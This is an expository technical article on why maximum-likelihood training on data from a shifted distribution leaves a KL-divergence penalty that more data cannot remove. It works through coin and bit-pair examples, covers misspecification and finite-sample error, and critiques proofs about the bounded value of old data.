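# Maximum-likelihood learning under distribution shift: why infinite data from the wrong distribution leaves a KL penalty

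## Likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model to data, chooses the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. Language models learn to predict the next word this way, and most neural network classifiers are trained the same way. The method learns the distribution that produced the training data. This often differs slightly from the distribution the model has to predict in use, because time has passed or because users write differently from the people who wrote the training text. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a phone's text auto-completion trained on hundred-year-old letters, which would suggest words that nobody uses any more. Collecting more letters of the same age helps only up to a point. Even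 with infinitely many, the model's loss stays above the lowest possible value by a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Stating that result exactly takes a few tools from information theory, most of which go back to Claude Shannon's work on telegraphs and telephones in the 1940s.

### Models and log loss

A model here is a probability distribution over outcomes. It assigns each possible outcome $x$ a probability $Q(x)$ between 0 and 1, and these probabilities sum to 1. For a language model, an outcome is a whole text, and the model computes the text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

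If the outcome $x$ occurs, the model's log loss is $-\log Q(x)$. A model that was certain of $x$ has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as $Q(x)$ approaches zero. In *Information Theory*, Hambly (2025) derives the logarithm from three modest requirements for any measure of surprise: it should vary continuously with the probability of the event, it should fall as that probability rises, and it should add up across independent events. Only $-\log$ meets all three, apart from the choice of base. With base 2 the unit is the bit, so an outcome with probability one half has a loss of 1 bit. With base $e$ the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Machine-learning papers mostly use nats; the examples below use bits because the numbers come out round.

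### Maximum likelihood is minimum average loss

Take $n$ independent observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a family of models $Q_\theta$, one for each setting of the parameters $\theta$. The likelihood of $\theta$ is the probability that $Q_\theta$ gives to the whole sample, which is the product of the individual probabilities. The logarithm is an increasing function, so taking it does not move the maximum, and it turns the product into a sum. Multiplying by $-1/n$ then turns the maximum into a minimum:

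$$\hat\theta_n = \arg\max_\theta \prod_{i=1}^n Q_\theta(x_i) = \arg\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log Q_\theta(x_i).$$

The expression on the right is the average log loss on the sample, so maximizing likelihood is exactly equivalent to minimizing that loss.

Bayes Bits Brains' *Minimum KL → Maximum Likelihood* uses sixteen measurements of foot length as an example. If the model family consists of all bell curves, maximum likelihood picks the one centred on the mean of the sixteen lengths. One could instead give each measured length a probability of 1/16 and every other length zero. This distribution matches the sample perfectly but is useless for prediction, because the loss on a seventeenth foot is infinite unless its length repeats one already seen.

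What does the average loss tend to as the sample grows? Write $P$ for the distribution that the data come from, and hold one model $Q$ fixed. The share of observations equal to $x$ tends to $P(x)$ by the law of large numbers, with probability 1, as Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, note for sources with finitely many symbols. So the average loss tends to

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x) \log Q(x),$$

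which is the cross-entropy: the average log loss of the model $Q$ on data from $P$. Valavi and colleagues add the speed of the approach. If the log losses have finite variance, the central limit theorem puts the gap between the sample average and the cross-entropy at the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times more data makes the estimate about ten times more precise.

The law of large numbers applies here because $Q$ is fixed. Fitted parameters depend on the sample, so the loss measured on that same sample tends to be too low. The sixteen-lengths model is the extreme case, with a very low training loss and an infinite test loss. Estimating the cross-entropy of a fitted model therefore requires fresh data. Showing that fitting converges to the right model requires the averages to converge uniformly over the whole family, which holds for well-behaved families but does not follow from the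 law of large numbers for a single $Q$.

### Entropy and the excess over it

How low can the cross-entropy go? The answer is the entropy of the source,

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x),$$

the average log loss of a model that has every probability exactly right. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, illustrates it with a source that emits four letters independently of one another. The table gives his source and his code for it, and adds a second source with the same letters but different habits.

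| Letter | Shannon's source | Code word | Log loss of the correct model | Changed source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit | 1/8 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits | 1/8 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits | 1/4 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits | 1/2 |

The entropy of Shannon's source is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75$ bits per letter. A model that gives every letter a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits per letter, 0.25 bits more than the entropy.

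That surplus is the KL divergence. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$ splits any cross-entropy in two:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) + \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

or, in short, $H(P,Q) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. The first term belongs to the source and no choice of model affects it. The second is the extra average log loss from predicting with $Q$ when the data come from $P$. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it for the problem of telling two statistical populations apart, and it goes under several other names, directed divergence among them, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* records.

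The split would be of little use if the second term could be negative, since some wrong model might then beat the right one. It cannot be. The proof in Hambly uses Jensen's inequality, which holds that for a convex function $f$ (one whose graph lies below its chords) the average of $f$ is at least $f$ of the average. The function $-\log$ is convex. Summing over the outcomes with $P(x) > 0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\left(-\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right) \;\ge\; -\log \sum_x P(x)\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = -\log\sum_x Q(x) \;\ge\; -\log 1 = 0.$$

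The last step holds because the probabilities in $Q$ add up to at most 1 over those outcomes. The divergence is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. Because $-\log$ is strictly convex, the first is an equality only if the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is the same for every outcome with $P(x) > 0$. The second is an equality only if $Q$ puts all its probability on those outcomes. The common ratio must then be 1, so $Q = P$.

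$H(P)$ is therefore the minimum cross-entropy, and only the correct distribution reaches it. For a fixed $P$, the model with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest KL divergence from $P$, because the two quantities differ by the constant $H(P)$. Bayes Bits Brains pictures the true distribution as a point and the family of models as a region. Fitting finds the point in the region nearest to the true distribution, with KL as the (slightly odd) measure of nearness.

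For natural language, the lowest achievable loss is well above zero. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, ignoring structure that spans more than about eight letters. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry at most 4.75 bits per symbol, so his estimate leaves about 2.4 bits of uncertainty per symbol. A model that uses more context can achieve a lower loss, because knowing more of the preceding text never raises the uncertainty about the next symbol. But a writer can usually continue in more than one way, and the resulting loss is not a fault in the model.

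### Code lengths and perplexity

Log loss can also be interpreted as the length of a message. In the table, no code word is the beginning of another, so a receiver can cut a string such as 010110 into 0, 10, 110 and read off A, B, C without any separators. Csiszár and Shields prove that a code with this property and lengths $L(x)$ exists exactly when $\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$, a condition known as the Kraft inequality. This limits the use of short code words, much as the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 limits the use of large probabilities. A code word of $L$ bits corresponds to giving the symbol probability $2^{-L}$, and the best length for a symbol of probability $P(x)$ is $-\log_2 P(x)$, rounded up where it is not a whole number. With these lengths, messages average at least $H(P)$ bits per symbol and less than $H(P) + 1$. Coding long blocks at once spreads the extra bits from rounding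 over many symbols, so that they add very little to each. Arithmetic coding does this for any model that predicts symbol by symbol, compressing a text of any length to within 2 bits of the model's total log loss on that text.

On this reading, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average number of extra bits per symbol that a sender uses when the code was built for the wrong source. Suppose the sender keeps Shannon's code while the source's probabilities change to those in the last column of the table. The entropy is still 1.75 bits, since the same four probabilities have only swapped letters. But the average message length is now $\tfrac18 \cdot 1 + \tfrac18 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 2.625$ bits, so the KL divergence is 0.875 bits. A code that gives every letter two bits requires no knowledge of the source and would be shorter on average, at 2 bits.

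Papers on language models often report perplexity in place of loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, which is $e$ to the power of the loss in nats or 2 to the power of the loss in bits. It gives the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. Four equally likely letters have a perplexity of 4, and the correct model of Shannon's source has $2^{1.75} \approx 3.4$. The outdated code on the changed source has $2^{2.625} \approx 6.2$, which is more than the number of letters. A KL divergence adds to the loss, so it multiplies the perplexity by its exponential. An excess of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the entropy of the text.

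### Why the order of the arguments matters

$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ generally differ, though both are 0.25 bits for Shannon's source and the uniform model. Hambly's example of two binary sources shows that ruling out something that happens is a far worse mistake than allowing for something that never does. The first source, $P$, emits 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the second, $Q$, emits only 0. Data from $P$ will eventually contain a 1, which the model $Q$ ruled out, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite. Data from $Q$ are all zeros, and the model $P$ gives each zero a probability of one half, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is only 1 bit per digit.

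The KL divergence averages over its first argument. A model's loss in use comes from the outcomes that actually occur, so the distribution to be predicted goes first and the model second. The reverse order would measure how well that distribution predicts samples drawn from the model, which is reasonable in some other parts of statistics but does not give the test loss.

New words can make the divergence infinite in practice. No text from 1900 contains "iPhone", so a model that copied the word frequencies of 1900 would give it a probability of zero. Valavi and colleagues avoid this by pooling the outcomes of all periods into one set and giving a tiny positive probability to any outcome missing from a period. The divergence is then finite but can still be large. If the model gives a new word a probability of one in a million, each appearance of that word adds about 20 bits to the log loss.

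### Training distribution, target distribution and kinds of shift

The target distribution $P_0$ generates the data the model must predict when in use. The training distribution $P_t$ generated the training data, where $t$ is the age of those data, following the notation of Valavi and colleagues. The same symbols also apply to shifts unrelated to time, such as from newspaper text to hospital notes, in which case $t$ is only a label. There is a shift whenever at least one outcome has different probabilities under $P_0$ and $P_t$.

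A learning curve plots expected test loss against the number of training examples $n$, where the expectation is over the random choice of training set and any randomness in the fitting. When training and test data both come from $P_0$, the curve typically has three parts, which Valavi and colleagues take from earlier measurements on deep networks. The loss is flat at first, when there is too little data to learn much, then falls roughly as a power of $n$ over a long middle range, and finally flattens towards a floor.

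The floor depends on the family of models. If the family contains the distribution to be learned, it is well specified, and the floor is the entropy. Valavi and colleagues assume this throughout their theory, along with an optimizer that always finds the best parameters. If the family does not contain the distribution, it is misspecified, and the floor exceeds the entropy by the KL divergence from the distribution to the best model in the family. For example, Shannon drew letters independently with the frequencies they have in English, which is as close to English as a model with independent letters can get, and the output began "OCRO HLI RGWR". Counting the letters in more books would not have improved it, because the model leaves out the dependence of each letter on its neighbours.

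Many tasks split an outcome into an input $x$ and an output $y$, such as an email and the label "spam", or a passage of text and its next word. A shift can then enter in two places. Under covariate shift the inputs change in frequency while the relation of output to input stays the same: a spam filter sees more emails about travel in July than in January, but any given email is as likely to be spam as before. Under conditional shift the relation itself changes: after an election, the right continuation of "the prime minister is" becomes a different name. The chain rule for KL divergence, which Hambly proves by factoring each joint probability into $P(x)P(y|x)$, gives each kind its own term:

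$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(x)\,\|\,P_t(x)\big)}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P_0(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(y|x)\,\|\,P_t(y|x)\big)}_{\text{outputs given inputs}}.$$

Pure covariate shift makes the second term zero, and pure conditional shift makes the first term zero. The second term weights each input by its target frequency $P_0(x)$, so a change in the relation between input and output adds to the divergence in proportion to how often the affected inputs occur in the target distribution.

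## Why unlimited training data do not remove the penalty

With enough data, maximum likelihood recovers the training distribution $P_t$, provided the model family contains it. The loss on the target distribution $P_0$ then approaches the cross-entropy of $P_t$ on data from $P_0$, which equals $H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t)$. Neither term depends on the sample size, so more data from $P_t$ cannot remove the KL penalty. This limit changes if the family does not contain $P_t$.

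### The limit when the family contains the training distribution

The proof is easiest with finitely many outcomes. Assume that the training examples are independent draws from $P_t$, that the family contains $P_t$, and that the optimizer always finds the model with the lowest training loss. Assume also that every model in the family gives every outcome a probability of at least some $\delta > 0$. The last condition is stronger than necessary, but it keeps the losses bounded.

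Let $f_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ training examples equal to $x$. The training loss of a model $Q$ is then $\hat L_n(Q) = -\sum_x f_n(x)\log Q(x)$, while its expected loss on fresh data from $P_t$ is $H(P_t,Q)$. Since $-\log Q(x)$ is never more than $\log(1/\delta)$, the two differ by at most

$$\varepsilon_n = \log(1/\delta)\sum_x |f_n(x) - P_t(x)|.$$

By the law of large numbers $\varepsilon_n$ tends to zero. The bound does not depend on $Q$, so it also covers the fitted model $\hat Q_n$, whose parameters depend on the sample. Therefore

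$$H(P_t,\hat Q_n) \;\le\; \hat L_n(\hat Q_n) + \varepsilon_n \;\le\; \hat L_n(P_t) + \varepsilon_n \;\le\; H(P_t) + 2\varepsilon_n.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat Q_n$ has the lowest training loss in a family that includes $P_t$. Subtracting $H(P_t)$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|\hat Q_n) \le 2\varepsilon_n$. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|\hat Q_n)} \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}$, with KL measured in nats. So $\hat Q_n(x)$ tends to $P_t(x)$ for every outcome $x$.

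The target distribution has played no part so far. It enters only when the fitted model has to predict data from $P_0$, and its loss there is

$$-\sum_x P_0(x)\log \hat Q_n(x) \;\longrightarrow\; -\sum_x P_0(x)\log P_t(x) = H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t).$$

More data from $P_t$ shrink $\varepsilon_n$ and do nothing else.

Some of the assumptions can be dropped. The argument needs independence only for the law of large numbers, which many sequences of dependent observations also obey. Shalizi's review, *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, notes that Halbert White's monograph on the subject covers "more or less dependent and heterogeneous data". The book relies throughout on uniform laws of large numbers, which play the role of the bound $\varepsilon_n$ above. With infinitely many outcomes, a uniform law has to come from the structure of the model family, and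 one must separately check that a small change in the model changes the target loss only slightly. The assumption about the optimizer is harder to defend for neural networks, because training is not guaranteed to find the best parameters.

### A coin whose bias changes

For example, a coin might come up heads 50% of the time in the training data and 80% of the time in the target data. The model family contains every possible bias, and maximum likelihood estimates the bias as the share of heads in the sample. The table gives the limits for this case and for the case with the training and target distributions swapped. All losses here and below are in nats per flip.

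| Heads in training | Heads in target | Training loss | Entropy of target | KL penalty | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

The penalty in the first row is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.193$, and in the second row it is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.223$. The second penalty is larger because the model trained on the biased coin gives tails a probability of only 0.2. Each tail therefore has a loss of 1.609 nats, and half of the target flips are tails.

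Comparing training loss with target loss would not reveal either penalty. In the first row the two losses are equal, because a model that gives both sides a probability of one half has the same loss on any coin, but a better model could lower the target loss by 0.193 nats per flip. In the second row the loss rises by 0.416 nats, of which 0.193 comes from the fair coin being harder to predict, which no model could avoid. Measuring the penalty requires the entropy of the target or, failing that, the loss of a good model trained on target data.

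A small sample can, by luck, give a target loss below the limit of 0.693. After 100 training flips of the fair coin, the share of heads is typically within about 0.05 of one half. A sample with 55 heads gives a target loss of 0.638, and one with 45 heads gives 0.758. After 10,000 flips, the loss typically falls between 0.687 and 0.699. More flips make the loss more predictable but do not lower the value it converges to.

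### When no model in the family is right

Real model families rarely contain the distribution that produced the data. The fit then tends to the model in the family that is closest to $P_t$ in KL divergence,

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|m),$$

where $m$ ranges over the family. This is the KL projection of $P_t$ onto the family. The earlier proof needs only small changes. With $m^*$ in place of $P_t$, the chain of inequalities gives $H(P_t,\hat Q_n) \le H(P_t,m^*) + 2\varepsilon_n$, so the fitted model's expected loss on the training distribution approaches the lowest the family allows. If the family is closed (it contains the limits of its own sequences) and $m^*$ is the only minimizer, then $\hat Q_n$ itself must approach $m^*$. The target loss tends to $H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m^*)$, and the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m^*)$.

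The target loss may not converge if two models fit the training distribution equally well. Suppose the training coin is fair but the family contains only two models, one with 40% heads and one with 60%. Both are equally far from the training distribution, so maximum likelihood selects the 40% model when the sample has fewer heads than tails and the 60% model when it has more. On a target with 80% heads, the 40% model has a loss of 0.835 and the 60% model has a loss of 0.592. As the sample grows, the fit keeps switching between the models, so the target loss keeps switching between these two values.

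Statisticians worked this theory out over about fifteen years. Peter Huber proved in 1967 that the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges, with approximately normal errors, when the model is wrong. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes his conditions as very mild. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike expressed the limit in terms of information. According to de Leeuw's commentary in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (2011), Akaike's analysis has the average log-likelihood ratio converging to the KL distance between the truth and the closest model in the family. De Leeuw adds that Akaike gave no precise regularity conditions for his expansions and calls the work an "ideas paper". White gave the general treatment in 1982, under the name quasi-maximum likelihood, and showed that the usual significance tests are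 invalid when the model is misspecified. His later monograph extends the result to dependent data. As restated in *Non-asymptotic bounds for quasi-MLE, misspecified models, and dependence under group sequential sampling* (2026), that theorem allows the closest model to change with the sample size, and the estimates are approximately normal around it.

The parameters of $m^*$ are also called the pseudo-true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this value as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". It also cautions that a corrected standard error describes how far the estimate is likely to be from the pseudo-true value, not whether that value is the one the analyst wanted. Similarly, under distribution shift, enough old data makes the error bars arbitrarily narrow around parameters that fit $P_t$.

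### A wrong model can have a smaller penalty

When the model family is misspecified, the resulting error sometimes cancels the error from the distribution shift instead of adding to it.

Let each outcome be a pair of bits. In the training distribution each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two agree 90% of the time, so 00 and 11 have probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 have 0.05 each. In the target distribution the bits are fair and independent, so all four pairs have probability 0.25. A family that can represent any distribution over pairs will learn the agreement, and its penalty is

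$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.25}{0.45} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.25}{0.05} = 0.511.$$

If the family is restricted to models in which the bits are independent, the loss is the sum of the losses on each bit, and each part is lowest when the model uses that bit's own frequency. Both bits are fair, so $m^*$ gives every pair a probability of 0.25. This equals $P_0$, so the penalty is zero. On the training distribution, however, this model is clearly worse than the one from the larger family, and its loss exceeds the entropy by $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|m^*) = 0.368$ nats. Anyone comparing the two families on held-out data from $P_t$ would therefore choose the larger one, whose model fails on the target.

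The difference between the two penalties has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m^*) - \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t) = \sum_x P_0(x)\log\frac{P_t(x)}{m^*(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average advantage of $P_t$ over $m^*$ in log loss, measured on target data. The same average over training data would be $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|m^*)$, which cannot be negative, but the average over $P_0$ can have either sign. Here it is $-0.511$, because the restricted family leaves out the agreement between the bits, which is the one regularity that disappeared. If the bits still agreed 90% of the time in the target, there would be no shift, and the independent model would still have an excess of 0.368 nats on the target.

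Only part of a misspecified model's penalty is due to the shift. Let $m_0$ be the best model in the family for the target, the one that training on unlimited data from $P_0$ would produce. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m_0)$ is due to the limits of the family. The rest, $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m^*) - \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m_0)$, comes from training on the wrong distribution. It cannot be negative, since $m_0$ is by definition at least as good on the target as $m^*$.

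### The cost of a finite sample

A model trained on the target distribution has no shift penalty, but it has only finitely many examples to learn from. In the classical theory, its expected excess loss is about $d/(2n)$ nats, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of target examples.

To derive this, let $\theta_0$ be the parameter vector for which $Q_{\theta_0} = P_0$, and expand $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|Q_\theta)$ around it. The divergence is zero at $\theta_0$ and has its minimum there, so the constant and linear terms vanish and

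$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|Q_\theta) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top I\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The Fisher information matrix $I$ contains the second derivatives of the expected loss, and the errors of the maximum-likelihood estimate are approximately normal with covariance $I^{-1}/n$. Where the loss curves more sharply, an error of a given size raises it more, but errors also tend to be smaller, and the two effects cancel. As a result, $2n\,\mathrm{KL}$ is approximately distributed as the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, which is a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom and mean $d$. The expected KL is therefore about $d/(2n)$.

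De Leeuw finds the same chi-square term in Akaike's paper, where the distance has an extra factor of 2. For a table of $K$ category probabilities, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) gives $K-1$ degrees of freedom, since the last probability follows from the others. A coin therefore has one parameter. A model fitted to 100 flips of the target coin has a typical excess of 0.005 nats, while one fitted to unlimited flips of the wrong coin has an excess of 0.193 nats.

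The training loss is too low by about the same $d/(2n)$, so the gap between test and training loss is about $d/n$. This is the correction in Akaike's information criterion, a widely used score for choosing between models. In a note on the criterion, David Kewei Lin derives a more general gap that reduces to $d/n$ when the model is correctly specified.

The formula requires quite a lot:

- The family must contain $P_0$, at a point inside the parameter space and not on its edge.
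- Different parameter values must give different distributions, so that $I$ has an inverse.
- The number of parameters must stay fixed while $n$ grows well beyond it.
- The examples must be independent, and the optimizer must find the maximum.

If the family does not contain $P_0$, the excess over the best model $m_0$ is still of order $1/n$, but it is generally no longer $d/(2n)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the covariance of the estimate as $B^{-1}MB^{-1}/n$, where $B$ is the average second derivative of the loss and $M$ is the covariance of its gradient. The same expansion as before gives an excess of $\mathrm{tr}(MB^{-1})/(2n)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. In a well-specified family, $M$ and $B$ are equal, so the trace is $d$. Shalizi points out that this equality generally fails under misspecification.

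Large neural networks violate the conditions more seriously. They can have more parameters than training examples, and many settings of their weights give the same predictions. Their test loss can also show double descent, rising as the model grows towards the size that just fits the training data and falling again beyond it. No formula proportional to $d$ can reproduce this pattern. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) instead bounds the excess with separate contributions from approximation error, two coding terms (batch regret and prior cost), and the difference between maximum likelihood and Bayesian prediction. For a language model, $d/(2n)$ is best used as a reminder that the sampling error disappears with more data, not as a prediction of how fast it does so.

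The formula also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. When they do, small errors in the parameters hardly matter, because the loss surface is flat at its minimum. *Squared families* (2025) proves a version of this for that class of models: on the training distribution, the fitted model's divergence approaches the projection's faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Under a shift, the target loss usually has a slope at $m^*$, so sampling errors raise or lower the loss by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. That is why 55 heads gave a lower loss than 45. These changes mostly cancel on average, but the remainder need not be $d/(2n)$. With a training coin at 0.8 and a target coin at 0.5, it is about $1.06/n$, roughly twice the classical value.

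In 100 flips of a coin with 80% heads, the chance of seeing no tails is about one in five billion. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives tails a probability of zero, and the loss on the next tail is infinite. An average that includes an infinite value is infinite, however rare that value is, so the expected excess of this estimator is infinite at every sample size. The formula $d/(2n)$ therefore describes typical samples, or an estimator that never assigns a probability of zero.

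### Outcomes that never occur in the training data

Under a shift, an infinite loss can be certain instead of rare. A model that copies the word frequencies of old text assigns zero probability to a new word, so its loss on that word is infinite at every sample size $n$, because no amount of old text contains the word. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* describes maximum likelihood as generally inadequate under this loss even without a shift, because it underestimates uncertainty.

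The usual remedy is smoothing, which moves a little probability to outcomes the sample lacks. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, so an outcome that occurred $N$ times among $n$ examples gets the probability $(N+1)/(n+K)$, where $K$ is again the number of possible outcomes. The loss is then finite at every sample size, but for an outcome that never occurs in training it is $\ln(n+K)$, which grows with $n$. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words and a new word makes up one in 10,000 words of the target text. Each appearance of the new word has a loss of 13.9 nats after a million words of training text and 20.7 after a billion, so its contribution to the average loss rises from 0.0014 to 0.0021 nats per word. This contribution grows slowly but without limit, because with more training data the model assigns the word an ever lower probability, which is correct for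 $P_t$.

A fixed amount of smoothing avoids this. Suppose the final model gives a weight of 99% to the fitted distribution and 1% to the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The loss on a new word then never exceeds $\ln(50{,}000/0.01) = 15.4$ nats, however much old text the model has learned from. Smoothing raises the loss on any other word by at most $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$ nats. By design, the smoothed model does not converge to $P_t$, because its family contains only distributions with a minimum probability for each word, which is the condition with $\delta$ in the proof above. The limit is therefore the misspecified one, and the size of the penalty depends partly on the minimum the modeller chose.

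Neural language models do not assign exact zeros, since their output layer turns any set of scores into positive probabilities, but this does not mean that training gives unseen outcomes sensible probabilities. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) proves that maximum-likelihood training minimizes only the KL divergence from the sample to the model, which does not directly constrain outcomes outside the sample. The probabilities of those outcomes depend on the model's architecture, its starting weights and how it generalizes from similar cases. Some of this generalization is good. For example, a new product name can get a reasonable probability after "I bought a new" because the training data contain many other names in that position, though the limit theorem cannot give a value for such a probability.

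### The proof in *Time and the Value of Data*

Valavi and colleagues use the limit to compare old data with current data. Their Proposition 1 states that a finite data set from $P_0$ can be worth as much as an unlimited one from $P_t$. This is correct under their assumptions, but the probability argument displayed in the proof appears to insert the KL term into the loss of the model trained on $P_0$. That model learns from the same distribution it has to predict, so its loss tends to $H(P_0)$ alone, and the KL term should instead appear in the loss of the model trained on $P_t$.

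The repair takes a few lines and needs only a consistent learning curve. Let $L_0(n)$ be the expected target loss of a model trained on $n$ examples from $P_0$. In a well-specified family with suitable smoothing, $L_0(n)$ tends to $H(P_0)$. If $P_t$ differs from $P_0$, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t)$ is greater than zero. By the definition of a limit there is then a finite $N$ such that, for every $n \ge N$,

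$$L_0(n) < H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t).$$

The right-hand side is the loss that remains after training on unlimited data from $P_t$, so training on $N$ current examples already gives a lower loss. The argument does not determine $N$, which depends on how fast the learning curve falls.

This result depends on the family being well specified. If it is not, the loss approaches $H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m_0)$ with current data and $H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m^*)$ with old data, and a finite $N$ is guaranteed to exist only if the old-data loss is strictly larger. In the two-bit example the two losses are equal, because the independent model that best fits the old pairs is also the correct model of the new ones. Unlimited old data then produce a perfect model of the target, while a model trained on $n$ current pairs must estimate two parameters and typically has an excess loss of about $1/n$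 nats.

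## The case that old data have bounded worth

A penalty in nats is hard to weigh against the cost of storing another year of records, so in *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness, Ardalani and Iansiti convert it into the amount of current data that would give the same loss as a given stock of old data. If that amount is finite even for an unlimited stock, a newcomer with enough recent data can build a more accurate model than an incumbent with decades of records.

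### Equivalent size

Let $L_t(n)$ be the expected target loss of a model trained on $n$ examples of age $t$, so that $L_0$ is the learning curve for current data. The equivalent size of the old data is the number of current examples that would give the same loss:

$$\bar n_t(n) = L_0^{-1}\big(L_t(n)\big).$$

In practice, one measures the loss of the model trained on old data, finds the point on the current-data learning curve with the same loss, and reads off the number of examples. The curve can be inverted this way wherever it is falling. In a well-specified family, it falls below the limiting loss for old data after finitely many examples, so even infinite old data are equivalent to a finite number of current examples.

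Suppose a coin came up heads 50% of the time in the training data and comes up heads 55% of the time now. The KL penalty is $0.55\ln 1.1 + 0.45\ln 0.9 = 0.005$ nats per toss. A model fitted to $m$ tosses of the current coin has an expected excess loss of about $1/(2m)$, which equals 0.005 at $m = 100$. So about 100 current tosses are worth as much as unlimited old ones. With 100 tosses, the estimated share of heads is typically off by 0.05, the same amount by which the coin has changed.

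A finite set of $n$ old tosses is worth less than this. A model trained on it has an excess loss of about $0.005 + 1/(2n)$, the penalty plus sampling error, so the equivalent size $m$ satisfies $1/m = 1/100 + 1/n$. Valavi and colleagues call the ratio $m/n$ the effectiveness of the data set.

| Old tosses | Excess loss (nats) | Equivalent size | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 50 | 0.50 |
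| 1,000 | 0.0055 | 91 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.0051 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 0.0050 | 100 | 0 |

How effective old data are therefore depends on the size of the set as well as its age. A set of 100 old tosses has lost half its value, and a set of 10,000 from the same coin has lost 99%.

Neural networks usually learn more slowly than the $1/(2m)$ of the coin, which makes the bound much larger. Take a hypothetical learning curve on which the excess loss after $n$ examples is $10n^{-0.25}$ nats. A penalty of 0.1 nats then corresponds to

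$$10n^{-0.25} = 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 100^4 = 10^8$$

current examples. If the penalty is only half as large, the equivalent size is 16 times as large, or 1.6 billion examples, because halving the excess on this curve takes $2^4$ times as much data. In general, a curve $cn^{-\beta}$ and a penalty $\delta$ give a bound of $(c/\delta)^{1/\beta}$. A small penalty combined with a flat learning curve can put the bound beyond the amount of current data that anyone could collect. The old data would then still be worth having, even though their worth is finite.

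### Data sets that mix several ages

A firm's archive usually contains records from many periods. If a fraction $\lambda_s$ of the examples has age $s$, the pooled set behaves like a sample from the mixture $\int_0^t P_s\,\lambda_s\,ds$, which does not depend on the set's size. Valavi and colleagues assign each pooled set an equivalent time, the single age $t^*$ at which the same number of examples would give the same loss. For example, an archive covering the last ten years might give the same loss as a set of equal size collected entirely four years ago.

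They also define a substitution function, the ratio of the equivalent sizes of two sets with the same number of examples but different ages. If 1,000 examples from last year are worth 800 current ones and 1,000 from five years ago are worth 400, replacing the older set with the newer one doubles the equivalent size. Plotting the ratio against age gives a substitution curve, which is steep where the distribution changes fast.

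Proposition 3 in *Time and the Value of Data* asserts that an equivalent time exists, but the proof appears to contain an error. It treats the penalty of the mixture as equal to the average of the penalties at the separate ages. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the correct relation is an inequality:

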